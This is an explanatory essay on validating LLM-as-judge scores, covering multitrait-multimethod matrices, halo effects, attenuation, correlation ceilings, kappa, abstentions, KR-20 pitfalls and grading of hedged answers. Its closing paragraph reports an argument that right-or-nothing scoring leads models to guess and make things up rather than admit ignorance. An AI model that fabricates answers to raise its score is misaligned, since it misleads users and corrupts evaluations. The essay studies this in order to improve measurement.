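Two tests of the same construct should correlate. If they don't, either test may be flawed or, as Cronbach and Meehl add, the idea of the construct may be wrong. To learn more, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and correlating every pair of scores. The resulting table is the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* ("trait" is their word for a property). A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with a different method of measuring the same property. It has *discriminant validity* if it does not agree too closely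 with measures of other properties.

Discriminant validity matters because every score reflects the method as well as the property being measured. In a study from 1920, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality, which seems too high to reflect the teachers' actual traits. The usual explanation is a *halo effect*, in which raters form one general impression that influences every rating they give.

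Data from 1934 show that ratings can mislead when there is nothing to compare them with. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same four traits. Ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but each rating correlated with the test of the same trait at 0.10 to 0.16.

A later study used the smallest possible design, with two traits and two methods. Peers rated 166 people on intelligence and effort, and the researcher also had an objective measure of each. Rated intelligence correlated at 0.46 with both measured intelligence and measured effort. The two ratings correlated at 0.66 with each other, but the two objective measures correlated at only 0.10. Campbell and Fiske conclude that the result "seriously depreciates" the otherwise impressive correlations between ratings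 and objective measures.

They don't require convergent correlations to be high in absolute terms. In the best set of personality ratings they could find, people's ratings of themselves correlated with their teammates' ratings of them at only 0.31 to 0.46 on the most valid traits. A judge that correlates at 0.25 with a check is below that range, but the rest of the matrix is more informative about the judge than that one correlation.

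### A matrix for a judge model

In this invented example, a judge scores a set of answers for correctness and for clarity. Separately, a sound correctness check measures correctness, and a reading test measures clarity by recording how many people can restate an answer's main point after reading it once. The figures in brackets show how well each measure correlates with itself when repeated.

| | Judge: correctness | Judge: clarity | Correctness check | Reading test |
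|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correctness | (0.85) | | | |
| Judge: clarity | 0.80 | (0.85) | | |
| Correctness check | 0.25 | 0.22 | (1.00) | |
| Reading test | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | (0.80) |

The convergent correlations are 0.25 for correctness and 0.35 for clarity. Campbell and Fiske compare such values with the rest of the matrix in four steps.

1. They should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. With a large sample, 0.25 and 0.35 might just qualify.
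2. Each should be higher than the correlations with a *different* property measured by a *different* method. The judge's correctness score fails here, since it correlates at 0.25 with the check and at 0.30 with the reading test.
3. Ideally, each should also be higher than the correlation between different properties measured by the *same* method. That figure is 0.80 for the judge, so both scores fail badly.
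4. The properties should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method measures them. Comparing patterns takes at least three properties, so this matrix is too small.

The judge's scores for clarity and correctness correlate at 0.80, almost as high as the 0.85 correlation between one of those scores and a repeat of it. Outside measures of clarity and correctness correlate at only 0.10, so the two properties are nearly unrelated in these answers, and accurate scores for them would be too. The judge probably forms one overall impression and uses it for both scores.

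Another calculation supports this. If the judge knows something about correctness beyond its general impression, then the answers it marks higher for correctness than for clarity should pass the check more often. When both scores have the same spread, the correlation between their difference and the check is

$$\frac{0.25 - 0.22}{\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.80}} \approx 0.05$$

so the judge's correctness score contains almost no information about the check that its clarity score lacks.

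Suppose a second judge's correctness score also correlates at 0.25 with the check, but at only 0.15 with the judge's own clarity score. The clarity score correlates at 0.65 with the reading test, the correctness score at only 0.05, and both are as repeatable as the first judge's scores. The second judge's scores distinguish the two properties, and its correctness score consistently measures something other than clarity that only partly overlaps with what the check measures. The different-properties view could well be true of this judge, although the matrix doesn't show what that other property is. There is little support for the view in the first judge's case. The correlation with the check doesn't distinguish the two judges on its own, because it is 0.25 for both.

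### How often judges give one impression

Judge models seem to mix properties up. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of language models as judges, reports that they often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, and tend to apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

People do this too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models mark 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, giving all five marks in a single response. He measured halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's marks after a statistical model had accounted for the quality of the essay and the strictness of the judge. A first comparison suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as trained human raters. When he compared judges and people on the same essays and scales, he found no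 credible evidence that the judges had more halo. Asking for each competency in a separate call halved the halo. A figure like 0.80 may therefore partly reflect how someone set up the judge, which a researcher can easily test by requesting the scores one at a time.

Judge scores can also disagree when they should agree. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) describes a system that decides when to offer a user a hint and then writes it. The researchers scored the same 199 hints with two rubrics, both based on an earlier system's definition of a good hint, and the scores correlated at 0.127. When a single judge scored the same hints twice, the agreement between its two sets of scores was 0.672, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement between the rubrics. Changing the rubric's wording changed what the judge measured, even though both rubrics were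 meant to measure the same property.

Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities when two methods fail to converge. Both methods may be inadequate, one may measure some other property, or the supposed property may not be a single thing. High correlations elsewhere in the matrix can help to identify the other property in the second case. The third possibility is especially relevant when a rubric covers "quality" or "safety" in general. In the studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* collected, the weakest correlations with experts were mostly for open-ended counselling and for clinical texts scored on many dimensions. GPT-4o's correlation with experts was only 0.483 on counselling responses scored for five subjective aspects of safety, while DeepSeek-R1's was 0.938 on behaviour, one narrower dimension of a different safety rubric. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is only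 suggestive.

### An excuse for any bad judge?

The obvious objection is that this view can excuse any instrument, however bad. A judge that picked its scores at random would also correlate weakly with the check, and its maker could claim that the weak correlation showed it measured a subtler property. Critics also can't count on researchers to test such claims. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists run the tests that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

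Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "rationalization is not construct validation" and that someone whose predictions keep failing can't go on claiming that the test measures the construct. They allow a researcher to reinterpret a test after a disappointing result, but the new interpretation then needs new data. Defenders of a judge model must therefore name the property it measures, choose another measure of that property, and show on fresh answers that the judge's score predicts that measure. If they say the score measures usefulness, it should predict whether people who read the answer go on to complete their task.

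Maintainers' decisions could serve as such a measure for code. In METR's study, 265 AI-written fixes passed the tests. They all have the same result on the check, so no judge's scores could correlate with it within that group. But a judge that measured code quality should give higher scores to the fixes maintainers would merge than to those they would reject. The study did not include a judge model, so whether any judge would do this is an open question.

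A measure that passes such tests can become more trustworthy than the standard people first used to assess it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first took it seriously because its readings roughly matched how hot things felt. They then found that different observers got the same reading, and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading every time. Today, when a thermometer reading conflicts with how hot something feels, people believe the thermometer. A judge's score could in principle become more trustworthy than a crude correctness check in the same way, but only if it passed such tests itself.

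The choice of the other measure matters because it can share the judge's weaknesses. Human votes for the better of two answers can have this problem. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that read only the surface form of the answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge that relied on the same surface features would agree with many of those votes without measuring quality. They propose a stricter test based on small edits, in which the verdict should change when an edit alters the property being judged and stay the same otherwise. For the first judge in the invented matrix, a researcher could replace one correct figure with a wrong one and leave the prose alone. The correctness score should then fall, and the clarity score should stay the same.

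*When to Assist and What to Suggest* compares one of its two rubrics with other evidence. The system it describes can write hints with or without a memory of earlier information. Automatic metrics and a human evaluation both favoured the hints written with memory, but two judge models using this rubric gave a higher average score to the hints written without memory (3.29 against 3.09, and 3.70 against 3.16). In most cases, the rubric's scores also followed people's actual uptake of the hints less closely than a plain exact match did. The researchers based no claim in the paper on the rubric, although they could have said that it captured some other virtue of a hint.

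## How a correlation can be low when both signals are good

A judge and a check can both measure correctness well and still correlate weakly. The coefficient $r$ also depends on random noise in the scores, the number of values each scorer can return, the mix of right and wrong answers, and the sample size. These effects follow formulas, so a researcher can calculate how much of a shortfall in $r$ they could explain.

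### Random noise

A judge whose output is sampled randomly may give the same answer a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. A check can vary too, for example when a software test depends on timing. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance across answers (the average squared deviation from the mean) that isn't measurement error. If the judge's scores have a variance of 1 and measurement error accounts for 0.3 of it, the reliability is 0.7.

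Noise spreads the marks out without making the two scorers rise and fall together any more than before. In the formula for $r$, the top stays the same on average while the bottom grows. If the noise in each score is unrelated to the true values and to the noise in the other score, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 \times R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 shows up as 0.8 × √0.42, or about 0.52. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect in 1904, and statisticians call it *attenuation*.

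Scoring more answers doesn't restore a correlation that measurement error has lowered. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) point out in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* that some measurement errors don't cancel out as the sample grows, so $r$ settles at the lowered value. They simulated two quantities with a true correlation of 0.8 and added noise with three-quarters of the variance of the true values. Both reliabilities were then 1/1.75, or 0.57, which gives an expected correlation of 0.46. *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology* has a similar simulation, in which 200 people's true scores on two tasks correlate at 0.71 and their noisy scores at 0.41. The same happens with real data. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, researchers lowered the reliability of people's task scores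 by using only part of the data, and the observed correlations tended to fall below the true ones.

Scoring each answer several times helps. Averaging five runs of the judge divides the variance of its noise by five, from 0.3 to 0.06, and raises its reliability from 0.7 to 0.7/0.76, or 0.92. The observed correlation in the example rises from 0.52 to 0.59. The correlation can't get much higher without a more reliable check.

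The formula fails if the two scorers share errors. A model by Saccenti and colleagues gives the size of the effect. If the true correlation is again 0.8 and the only error is a shared one with three-quarters of the variance of the true values, the measured correlation is 0.89 when the error pushes both scores the same way and 0.03 when it pushes them in opposite directions.

Reliability also reflects only errors that change from one run to the next. A judge that always overrates long answers can give the same marks on every run and still often be wrong. Attenuation can explain a low correlation caused by noise in the judge's marks, but not one caused by this kind of bias.

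### Cutting quality into right and wrong

Answers vary in quality by degree, but a correctness check returns only two values. Suppose that answer quality is normally distributed, that the check passes every answer above a certain level, and that the judge's score tracks quality perfectly. The correlation is still below 1 because the judge gives an excellent answer a higher score than a barely acceptable one, while the check gives both a 1. A plot of the judge's scores against the check's results therefore can't be a straight line.

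To find the highest possible $r$, measure quality $z$ in standard deviations from the average. Let $c$ be the cut-off, $p$ the share of answers that pass, and $f(z)$ the height of the bell curve at $z$. The average of $z$ is zero, so the average product of the two scorers' deviations is just the average of $z$ times the check's verdict. Only passing answers contribute to it:

$$\int_c^{\infty} z\,f(z)\,dz = f(c)$$

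The judge's marks have a standard deviation of 1 and the check's verdicts have one of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Hence

$$r_{\max} = \frac{f(c)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

| Base rate | $f(c)$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Highest possible $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.798 |
| 80% | 0.280 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| 90% | 0.175 | 0.300 | 0.585 |
| 95% | 0.103 | 0.218 | 0.473 |
| 99% | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.268 |

So a judge that ranks every answer correctly can reach a correlation of at most 0.80, and its correlation stays below 0.5 on an easy benchmark where 95% of the answers are right.

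*Maximal point‐polyserial correlation for non‐normal random distributions* (Barbiero, 2024) gives this formula, which goes back to Karl Pearson, and explains the general rule behind it. Two quantities can reach $r$ = 1 only if their distributions have the same shape, so that shifting and stretching one produces the other. Otherwise the maximum correlation is lower, sometimes much lower. Barbiero's most extreme example uses two skewed quantities whose logarithms are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Even if the two always rise together and each completely determines the other, their correlation is only about 0.014.

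The ceiling depends on how the judge's marks are distributed, so 0.80 is not the limit for every judge. If the marks are spread evenly over the scale instead of following a bell curve, the ceiling is 0.87 at a base rate of 50% and 0.52 at 90%. If the judge gives nearly every answer one of two marks, the ceiling can approach 1. The calculation also assumes that quality is continuous and that an answer is correct when its quality passes a threshold. That is plausible for an essay, or for a long answer that fails if any part of it is wrong, but less so for a question that asks for a single date. A judge that could identify the correct date could give full marks to the right answers and none to the others, and its marks would then have a correlation of 1 with the check.

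Most of the loss in correlation comes from the check having only two values, not from the coarseness of the judge's scale. Barbiero's formula for more than two categories shows that a judge that sorts normally distributed quality into five equally common marks still has a correlation of 0.94 with the quality itself, or 0.89 with three marks.

A lower coefficient can still be useful for comparisons. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested whether 62 models' explanations mention the words that influenced their answers. They inserted a word into each question and correlated whether the explanation mentioned it with how far it shifted the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. They then replaced the size of the shift with a yes-or-no measure of whether the model's top answer changed. Across combinations of model,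 dataset and prompt, the resulting correlation accounted for 92% of the variation in the original one. Researchers who only want to know which of several judges tracks a check best may therefore lose little by using a binary check, as long as all the judges score the same answers.

### Different pass rates

Researchers often apply a pass mark to the judge's scores, so that both scorers return only pass or fail. Pearson's formula then simplifies to the *phi coefficient*. Let $a$ be the number of answers that both scorers pass, $d$ the number both fail, $b$ the number only the judge passes and $c$ the number only the check passes:

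$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

For the hundred invented answers with a correlation of 0.44, phi depends heavily on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, both scorers pass 60 answers and both fail 10. The judge alone passes 10 and the check alone passes 20, so phi is 400/1833, or 0.22. With a pass mark of 5, phi is 0.61.

Two scorers with different pass rates can't reach a phi of 1, because some answers must get a pass from one and a fail from the other. The best case is that the lenient scorer passes every answer that the strict one passes. If the strict scorer passes a share $s$ of the answers and the lenient one a share $l$, the ceiling is

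$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-l)}{l(1-s)}}$$

With pass rates of 50% and 90%, this is √(0.05/0.45), or 0.33. With rates of 80% and 90%, it is 0.67.

In the invented code-review case, 80 of 100 fixes pass the tests and maintainers would merge 20. The correlation is 0.25, which is its ceiling. The earlier example of a perfect judge and a check that fails half of the correct answers is also at its ceiling, with a correlation of 0.41. A correlation at the ceiling shows that the scorers differ only in how strict they are. The maintainers had good reason to be stricter than the tests, but the check was wrong to be stricter than the judge.

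### Five names for one number

Papers on judge models often report several correlation coefficients. With pass-or-fail verdicts, this can make one piece of evidence look like several. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that Pearson's $r$, Spearman's coefficient, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient are always equal when both scorers return two values and each uses both of them.

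The last two are other names for Pearson's $r$. For Spearman's coefficient, all the fails tie for one average rank and all the passes for another, so the ranks also have only two values. Replacing one pair of values with another doesn't change $r$ as long as the order stays the same.

Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of answers that both scorers put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. The scorers agree on the order only when one answer passed both and the other failed both, which is true of $a \times d$ pairs. They put $b \times c$ pairs in opposite orders. The difference, $ad - bc$, is the numerator of phi, and the adjustment for ties gives the denominator.

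The coefficients aren't equivalent for graded scores, because tied marks and unequal gaps between marks affect them differently. Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on judge models, and those that reported several correlations had mostly calculated them from graded scores. Their result is therefore more a warning for researchers who turn rubrics into yes-or-no criteria than proof that earlier papers reported redundant correlations.

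### Base rates and the kappa paradox

A judge's correlation with a check also depends on how many of the answers are correct. Take a judge with a false-accept rate of 0.2 and a false-reject rate of 0.1, and a check that makes no mistakes. At a base rate of $p$, the judge passes a share $J = 0.9p + 0.2(1-p)$ of all answers. It passes right answers more often than wrong ones by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the correlation works out as

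$$r = 0.7 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{J(1-J)}}$$

| Base rate | Accuracy | $r$ | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 88.0% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 89.0% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 89.5% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 99% | 89.9% | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The judge's error rates on right and wrong answers stay the same as the base rate rises. Its accuracy rises because right answers, on which it errs less often, become more common. Its correlation with the correctness check falls because the right answers it fails begin to outnumber the wrong answers it catches. When 50% of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge fails 450, of which 50 are correct. When 95% are correct, it fails 135, of which 95 are correct.

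This matters when researchers compare a judge's results over time. If they validate a judge on a weak model's answers and later validate it again on a strong model's answers, the correlation may fall sharply even though the judge is no worse.

Cohen's kappa corrects the share of answers on which two scorers agree, $A$, for the share $E$ that they would agree on by chance, given how often each of them passes an answer:

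$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

The judge and the check agree on 80 of the hundred invented answers whether the pass mark is 5 or 3, but kappa differs because of the correction. With a pass mark of 5, the judge passes 60% of the answers and the check passes 80%, so $E$ is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and kappa is 0.24/0.44, or 0.55. With a pass mark of 3, the judge passes every answer, so $E$ is 0.8, the same as $A$, and kappa is 0.

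Rao and Callison-Burch show that kappa and phi are equal when both scorers pass the same share of answers. Otherwise kappa is closer to zero (unless both coefficients are zero), and the gap grows with the difference in pass rates. With a pass mark of 5, for example, phi is 0.61 and kappa is 0.55. Like $r$, kappa doesn't show which scorer is stricter.

The last rows of the table show the *kappa paradox*, in which agreement is high but kappa is low. At a base rate of 95%, the judge agrees with the check on 89.5% of the answers, but chance alone would give 82.85% because both scorers pass most answers. Agreement can therefore exceed chance by at most 17.15 percentage points, and the judge's errors remove 10.5 of those.

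The low kappa correctly shows that the judge adds little to what we already know about these answers from the base rate. Someone who passed every answer without reading it would be right 95% of the time, more often than the judge. The low kappa is misleading only as a description of the judge, whose kappa would be 0.70 on a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

### When the judge abstains

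Some judges can return a third verdict, such as "cannot assess", when the answer does not contain enough information. Here it is the judge that declines to decide, not the model that wrote the answer. Rao and Callison-Burch describe three ways of handling such verdicts and apply them to an invented table of 100 decisions:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
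| Person: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Person: not met | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Person: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Excluding every case where either side abstained leaves 70 decisions, with 71.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.42. Counting each abstention as "not met" keeps all 100 and gives 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.39. Treating "cannot assess" as a separate verdict gives 60% and 0.37.

The differences are small in this table, but the three figures measure different things. The first covers only the cases that both sides decided. If judges abstain mainly on hard cases, it will be too high as an estimate for all cases, and a judge could raise its figure by abstaining more. The second does not distinguish between a judge that abstains and one that wrongly claims to know that a criterion is not met. The third keeps the distinction, but someone has to decide whether confusing "met" with "cannot assess"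 is as bad as confusing "met" with "not met".

The five coefficients also stop being equivalent when there is a third verdict. To calculate Pearson's $r$, a researcher has to give "cannot assess" a number, and no choice is obviously right. A common choice is halfway between the numbers for "met" and "not met", but even then Spearman's coefficient generally differs from Pearson's. The two are guaranteed to match only if "met" and "not met" are equally common.

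### Small samples

A correlation from a small sample may be low by chance. The usual way to calculate its margin of error, from the statistician Ronald Fisher, first converts $r$ to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r$ = 0.2 on 50 answers, $z$ is 0.203 and its standard error is 0.146. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to $r$ gives a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.45, so the result is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. On 500 answers, the interval would be 0.11 to 0.28.

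Fisher's method is only a rough guide when one score is a pass or a fail, especially if nearly all the answers pass. Suppose 48 of 50 answers are correct and the judge wrongly fails five of the correct ones. If it catches both wrong answers, the correlation is 0.51. If it catches one, the correlation is 0.24, and if it catches neither, it is −0.07. The correlation is imprecise here because only two answers are wrong.

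If a judge checks ten criteria on each answer, one misreading may affect several of them, so counting each criterion separately can also exaggerate how much independent evidence there is. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend estimating the margin of error with a *bootstrap* that draws whole answers at random from the sample, with repeats, and recalculates the coefficient each time. Drawing single criteria would usually make the margin of error too small.

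### Reliability figures that describe the answers

Dividing $r$ by the square root of the judge's reliability is meant to correct for attenuation and recover the true correlation, but some of the standard reliability statistics don't measure the judge. Zhu (2026) shows this in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, using a judge whose errors are known exactly.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question has a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contains a random selection of them. When a claim is missing, the answer often includes a distractor, a sentence of similar length on the same topic that asserts something else. One answer about refrigerators says that evaporation releases heat *into* the interior. Because Zhu knew which claims each answer contained, the gold labels had no errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each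 claim was present, and returned ten usable verdicts for 180 of the answers.

The judge was good. It got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong, and its total scores correlated with the true totals at 0.921. Nearly all of its mistakes were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard measure of a test's reliability for yes-or-no items. It requires no gold labels and only one run of the judge:

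$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of items on the checklist, $p_j$ is the share of answers that satisfy item $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. If an answer that satisfies one item is no more likely to satisfy the others, $s^2$ is about as large as the sum in the formula and KR-20 is near zero. If some answers satisfy most items and others satisfy few, the totals vary more and KR-20 rises.

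KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the gold labels. A scorer that never makes a mistake therefore gets practically the same result as the judge on these answers, so it would be wrong to treat 0.522 as the judge's reliability and conclude that almost half of the variation in its scores was error.

The near-identical figures are partly a coincidence. If the judge's mistakes had been independent, they would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but they clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised it again. The sample also had only 13 questions with usable verdicts, so the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.07.

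Zhu's simulations make the point more firmly. They vary two things: how often a simulated judge is wrong, and how much the answers differ in the share of claims they contain. At a spread of 0, every answer has the same chance of containing any given claim. At a spread of 0.8, that chance ranges from 10% for some answers to 90% for others. The table gives the average KR-20:

| Spread of the answers | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
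|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.174 |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.451 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.457 |

At the real judge's error rate, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the answers. A judge with 10% errors at a spread of 0.6 has almost the same KR-20 (0.451) as one with 20% errors at a spread of 0.8 (0.457). The results barely changed when Zhu made the simulated errors lenient, like the real judge's.

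Statisticians call this *range restriction*, and it affects correlations too. Suppose the noise in a judge's scores has a variance of 1. If the answers come from both strong and weak models and the variance in their true quality is 4, the judge's reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. If the answers all come from strong models and the variance in quality falls to 1, the judge's reliability is 0.5. The highest correlation its scores could have with a noise-free measure of quality falls from 0.89 to 0.71.

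KR-20 can't be used to correct $r$ for the judge's errors. For Zhu's judge, the correction gives 0.921/√0.522, or 1.27, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The correction fails because KR-20 counts it as error when an answer contains one claim but not another. The judge and the gold labels cover the same ten claims, so this variation doesn't make them disagree.

Two related statistics have similar problems. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the answers. The "dependability index" for the same decisions was 0.600, and it was even lower, 0.543, for the error-free labels. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.812 for the judge and 0.781 for the labels. It estimates whether an answer would get the same pass-or-fail result on a much longer checklist, so it is weak evidence of whether the judge applied the actual checklist correctly.

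Running the judge again doesn't fully solve the problem. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, two runs gave identical scores, which makes the reliability 1.000 however bad the judge is. Zhu argues that a claim about the judge needs gold labels or a study that changes something on the scoring side, such as the wording of the instructions. Such a study needs more than a few wordings. In simulations with three wordings, a coefficient that averaged 0.865 ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 in the middle 90% of simulated studies.

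Zhu's experiment used a single judge, whose task was closer to spotting sentences than to deciding whether a free-form answer is correct. The error rate also excludes the 30 answers without usable verdicts, and would be 18.3% if every missing verdict counted as wrong. These limits affect how good the judge looks, but they don't affect the argument about KR-20, which holds because the formula does not distinguish the judge's mistakes from real differences between the answers.

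### How much the arithmetic can explain

Each of these effects lowers $r$ by a limited amount, so naming one is not enough to explain a low correlation. The limit for uneven scores is simple to find. If we sort the judge's marks and the check's verdicts separately from lowest to highest and pair them in that order, the correlation between the sorted lists is the highest that these marks and verdicts allow.

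Sorting the hundred invented answers pairs all 20 fails with marks of 3, the lowest that the judge used. The products of the deviations then add up to 26 instead of 16, and the correlation is 26/36, or 0.72. With marks this bunched and a base rate of 80%, $r$ can't exceed 0.72. The further drop to 0.44 must arise because the judge mismarked some answers, the check passed or failed some incorrectly, or the two measure different properties.

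Noise in the judge's scores further reduces the highest correlation it can reach. The first judge in the invented matrix had a reliability of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.25 with a perfectly repeatable check. If its noise-free scores followed a bell curve and 90% of the answers were correct, a judge that tracked quality perfectly apart from this noise would reach a correlation of 0.585 × √0.85, or 0.54. Dividing 0.25 by 0.54 gives an estimated correlation of 0.46 between the judge's score and the underlying quality, which is still far from 1. Sampling error would hardly explain the gap even with only 50 answers, since the 95% interval around 0.25 would end at 0.49, below 0.54.

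The figure of 0.585 already accounts for 90% of the answers passing, so multiplying it by a further factor for the base rate or for unequal pass rates would count the same imbalance twice. This could make a low correlation look acceptable for almost any judge.

The base rate also explains less of a low correlation than it seems to when both scorers return only pass or fail. Two scorers that apply the same standard without errors have a correlation of 1 whether 50% or 95% of the answers are correct. An uneven sample lowers the correlation only by magnifying the effect of errors, and the size of those errors can be calculated. At a base rate of 95%, the judge that passes a fifth of the wrong answers and fails a tenth of the right ones has a correlation of 0.45 with an error-free check. If a judge with the same false-reject rate has a correlation of only 0.1 at that base rate, it must be passing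 about three-quarters of the wrong answers.

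## Whether hedging makes an answer less correct

Of the hundred invented answers, 20 are right but hedged, and they are the largest group on which the judge and the check disagree. The check passes them, but the judge gives them only a 3. The correlation between the judge's scores and the check is 0.44. It would have been 0.94 if the judge had given these answers a 5, or 0.95 if the check had failed them instead. The correlation is low mainly because the judge penalises hedges and the check doesn't, and it would be high if both treated hedges the same way.

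### Two views of a hedge

One view is that correctness depends only on what an answer claims about the world. "I think it was 1953" and "It was 1953" name the same year, so they would be equally correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) starts from the assumption that phrases such as "I am unsure" don't affect whether an answer is true. On this view, a correctness score should ignore hedges, and a judge that marks them down is making a mistake.

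The other view is that an answer includes its stated confidence. A nurse who reads "the maximum dose is 40 mg" may act on it, while one who reads "I think the maximum dose is 40 mg" will probably check it first. If the true maximum is 20 mg, the hedge may have prevented an overdose. Both answers get the same low score if the scoring method doesn't count the hedge.

On this second view, a hedge makes a right answer less useful, because the reader has to check it, but it also makes a wrong answer less harmful. A judge that takes off points for every hedge counts only the first effect. It gives the lowest marks to hedged wrong answers, although they are better than unhedged ones.

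Under the first view, "It was either 1953 or 1954" would be a fully correct answer about Everest because it is true, but most people would say it doesn't quite answer the question of which year it was. A scoring rule therefore also has to specify how specific an answer must be.

### How published rules treat hedges

Under the prompt in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, SimpleQA's grader accepts a hedged answer only if the response contains the full stored answer and nothing that contradicts it. A wrong statement is still marked wrong if it is hedged. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives the example of a question about who scored in a football match. A response that names the right player but adds, with some doubt, that a second player also scored is graded incorrect.

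A response can also list several candidates without choosing one. In an example from the original SimpleQA prompt, a response offers three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters, one of them right, and the grader must mark it incorrect. *SimpleQA Verified* classifies almost the same response as "not attempted". Its revised rule allows a response to mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one as the most likely, and the grader then marks only that one.

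Two other studies set rules that apply to hedged answers, one stricter and one looser. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested methods for estimating a model's uncertainty and used GPT-5 to grade the answers. For questions with a single right answer, the grading prompt marks "X or Y" and "maybe X or Y" as incorrect unless every candidate is right. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, told their grader, GPT-4o, to accept a response if any part of it matches the correct answer. The grader also sees a typical wrong answer from the dataset and must fail any response that matches it.

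The table applies these rules and two kinds of string match to three answers to the question "When did people first reach the summit of Everest?" The stored answer is 1953.

| Rule | "I think it was 1953" | "It was either 1953 or 1954" | "Probably 1953, possibly 1954" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| *SimpleQA Verified* | correct | not attempted | correct |
| Goloburda and colleagues | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
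| Ibrahim and colleagues | correct | correct, with an exception | correct, with an exception |
| Answer contains "1953" | correct | correct | correct |
| Answer is exactly "1953" | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

The exception is when the stored wrong answer is 1954. The response then matches both the right and the wrong answer, and the prompt has no rule for which match takes priority.

All four grader prompts pass the plain hedge, so there is near-consensus that "I think" doesn't make a right answer wrong. The second candidate gets three different verdicts. A weak correlation between a judge's scores and "correctness" on hedged answers could therefore change if researchers switched from one published rule to another, even with the same judge and answers.

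Even a written rule can be unclear about hedging. *Cortex* (2026), a paper about storing information in a model's parameters, uses a short grading prompt with three labels, modelled on SimpleQA's. The prompt reserves "not attempted" for refusals, "I don't know" responses, and responses too vague to make a claim, so "I think it was 1953" should not get that label. But the paper describes the label as also including "uncertainty". Most prompts for graded scores have no rule on hedging, so its effect on the score depends on the judge model.

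### Rewards for guessing and for abstaining

Scoring rules also affect how often a model can expect a higher score from answering than from abstaining. Suppose a model has a probability $q$ of getting a question right. If a right answer scores 1 and both errors and abstentions score 0, guessing scores $q$ on average, which is better than abstaining even when $q$ is 1%. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that such scoring encourages models to make things up, because the best policy is never to admit ignorance.

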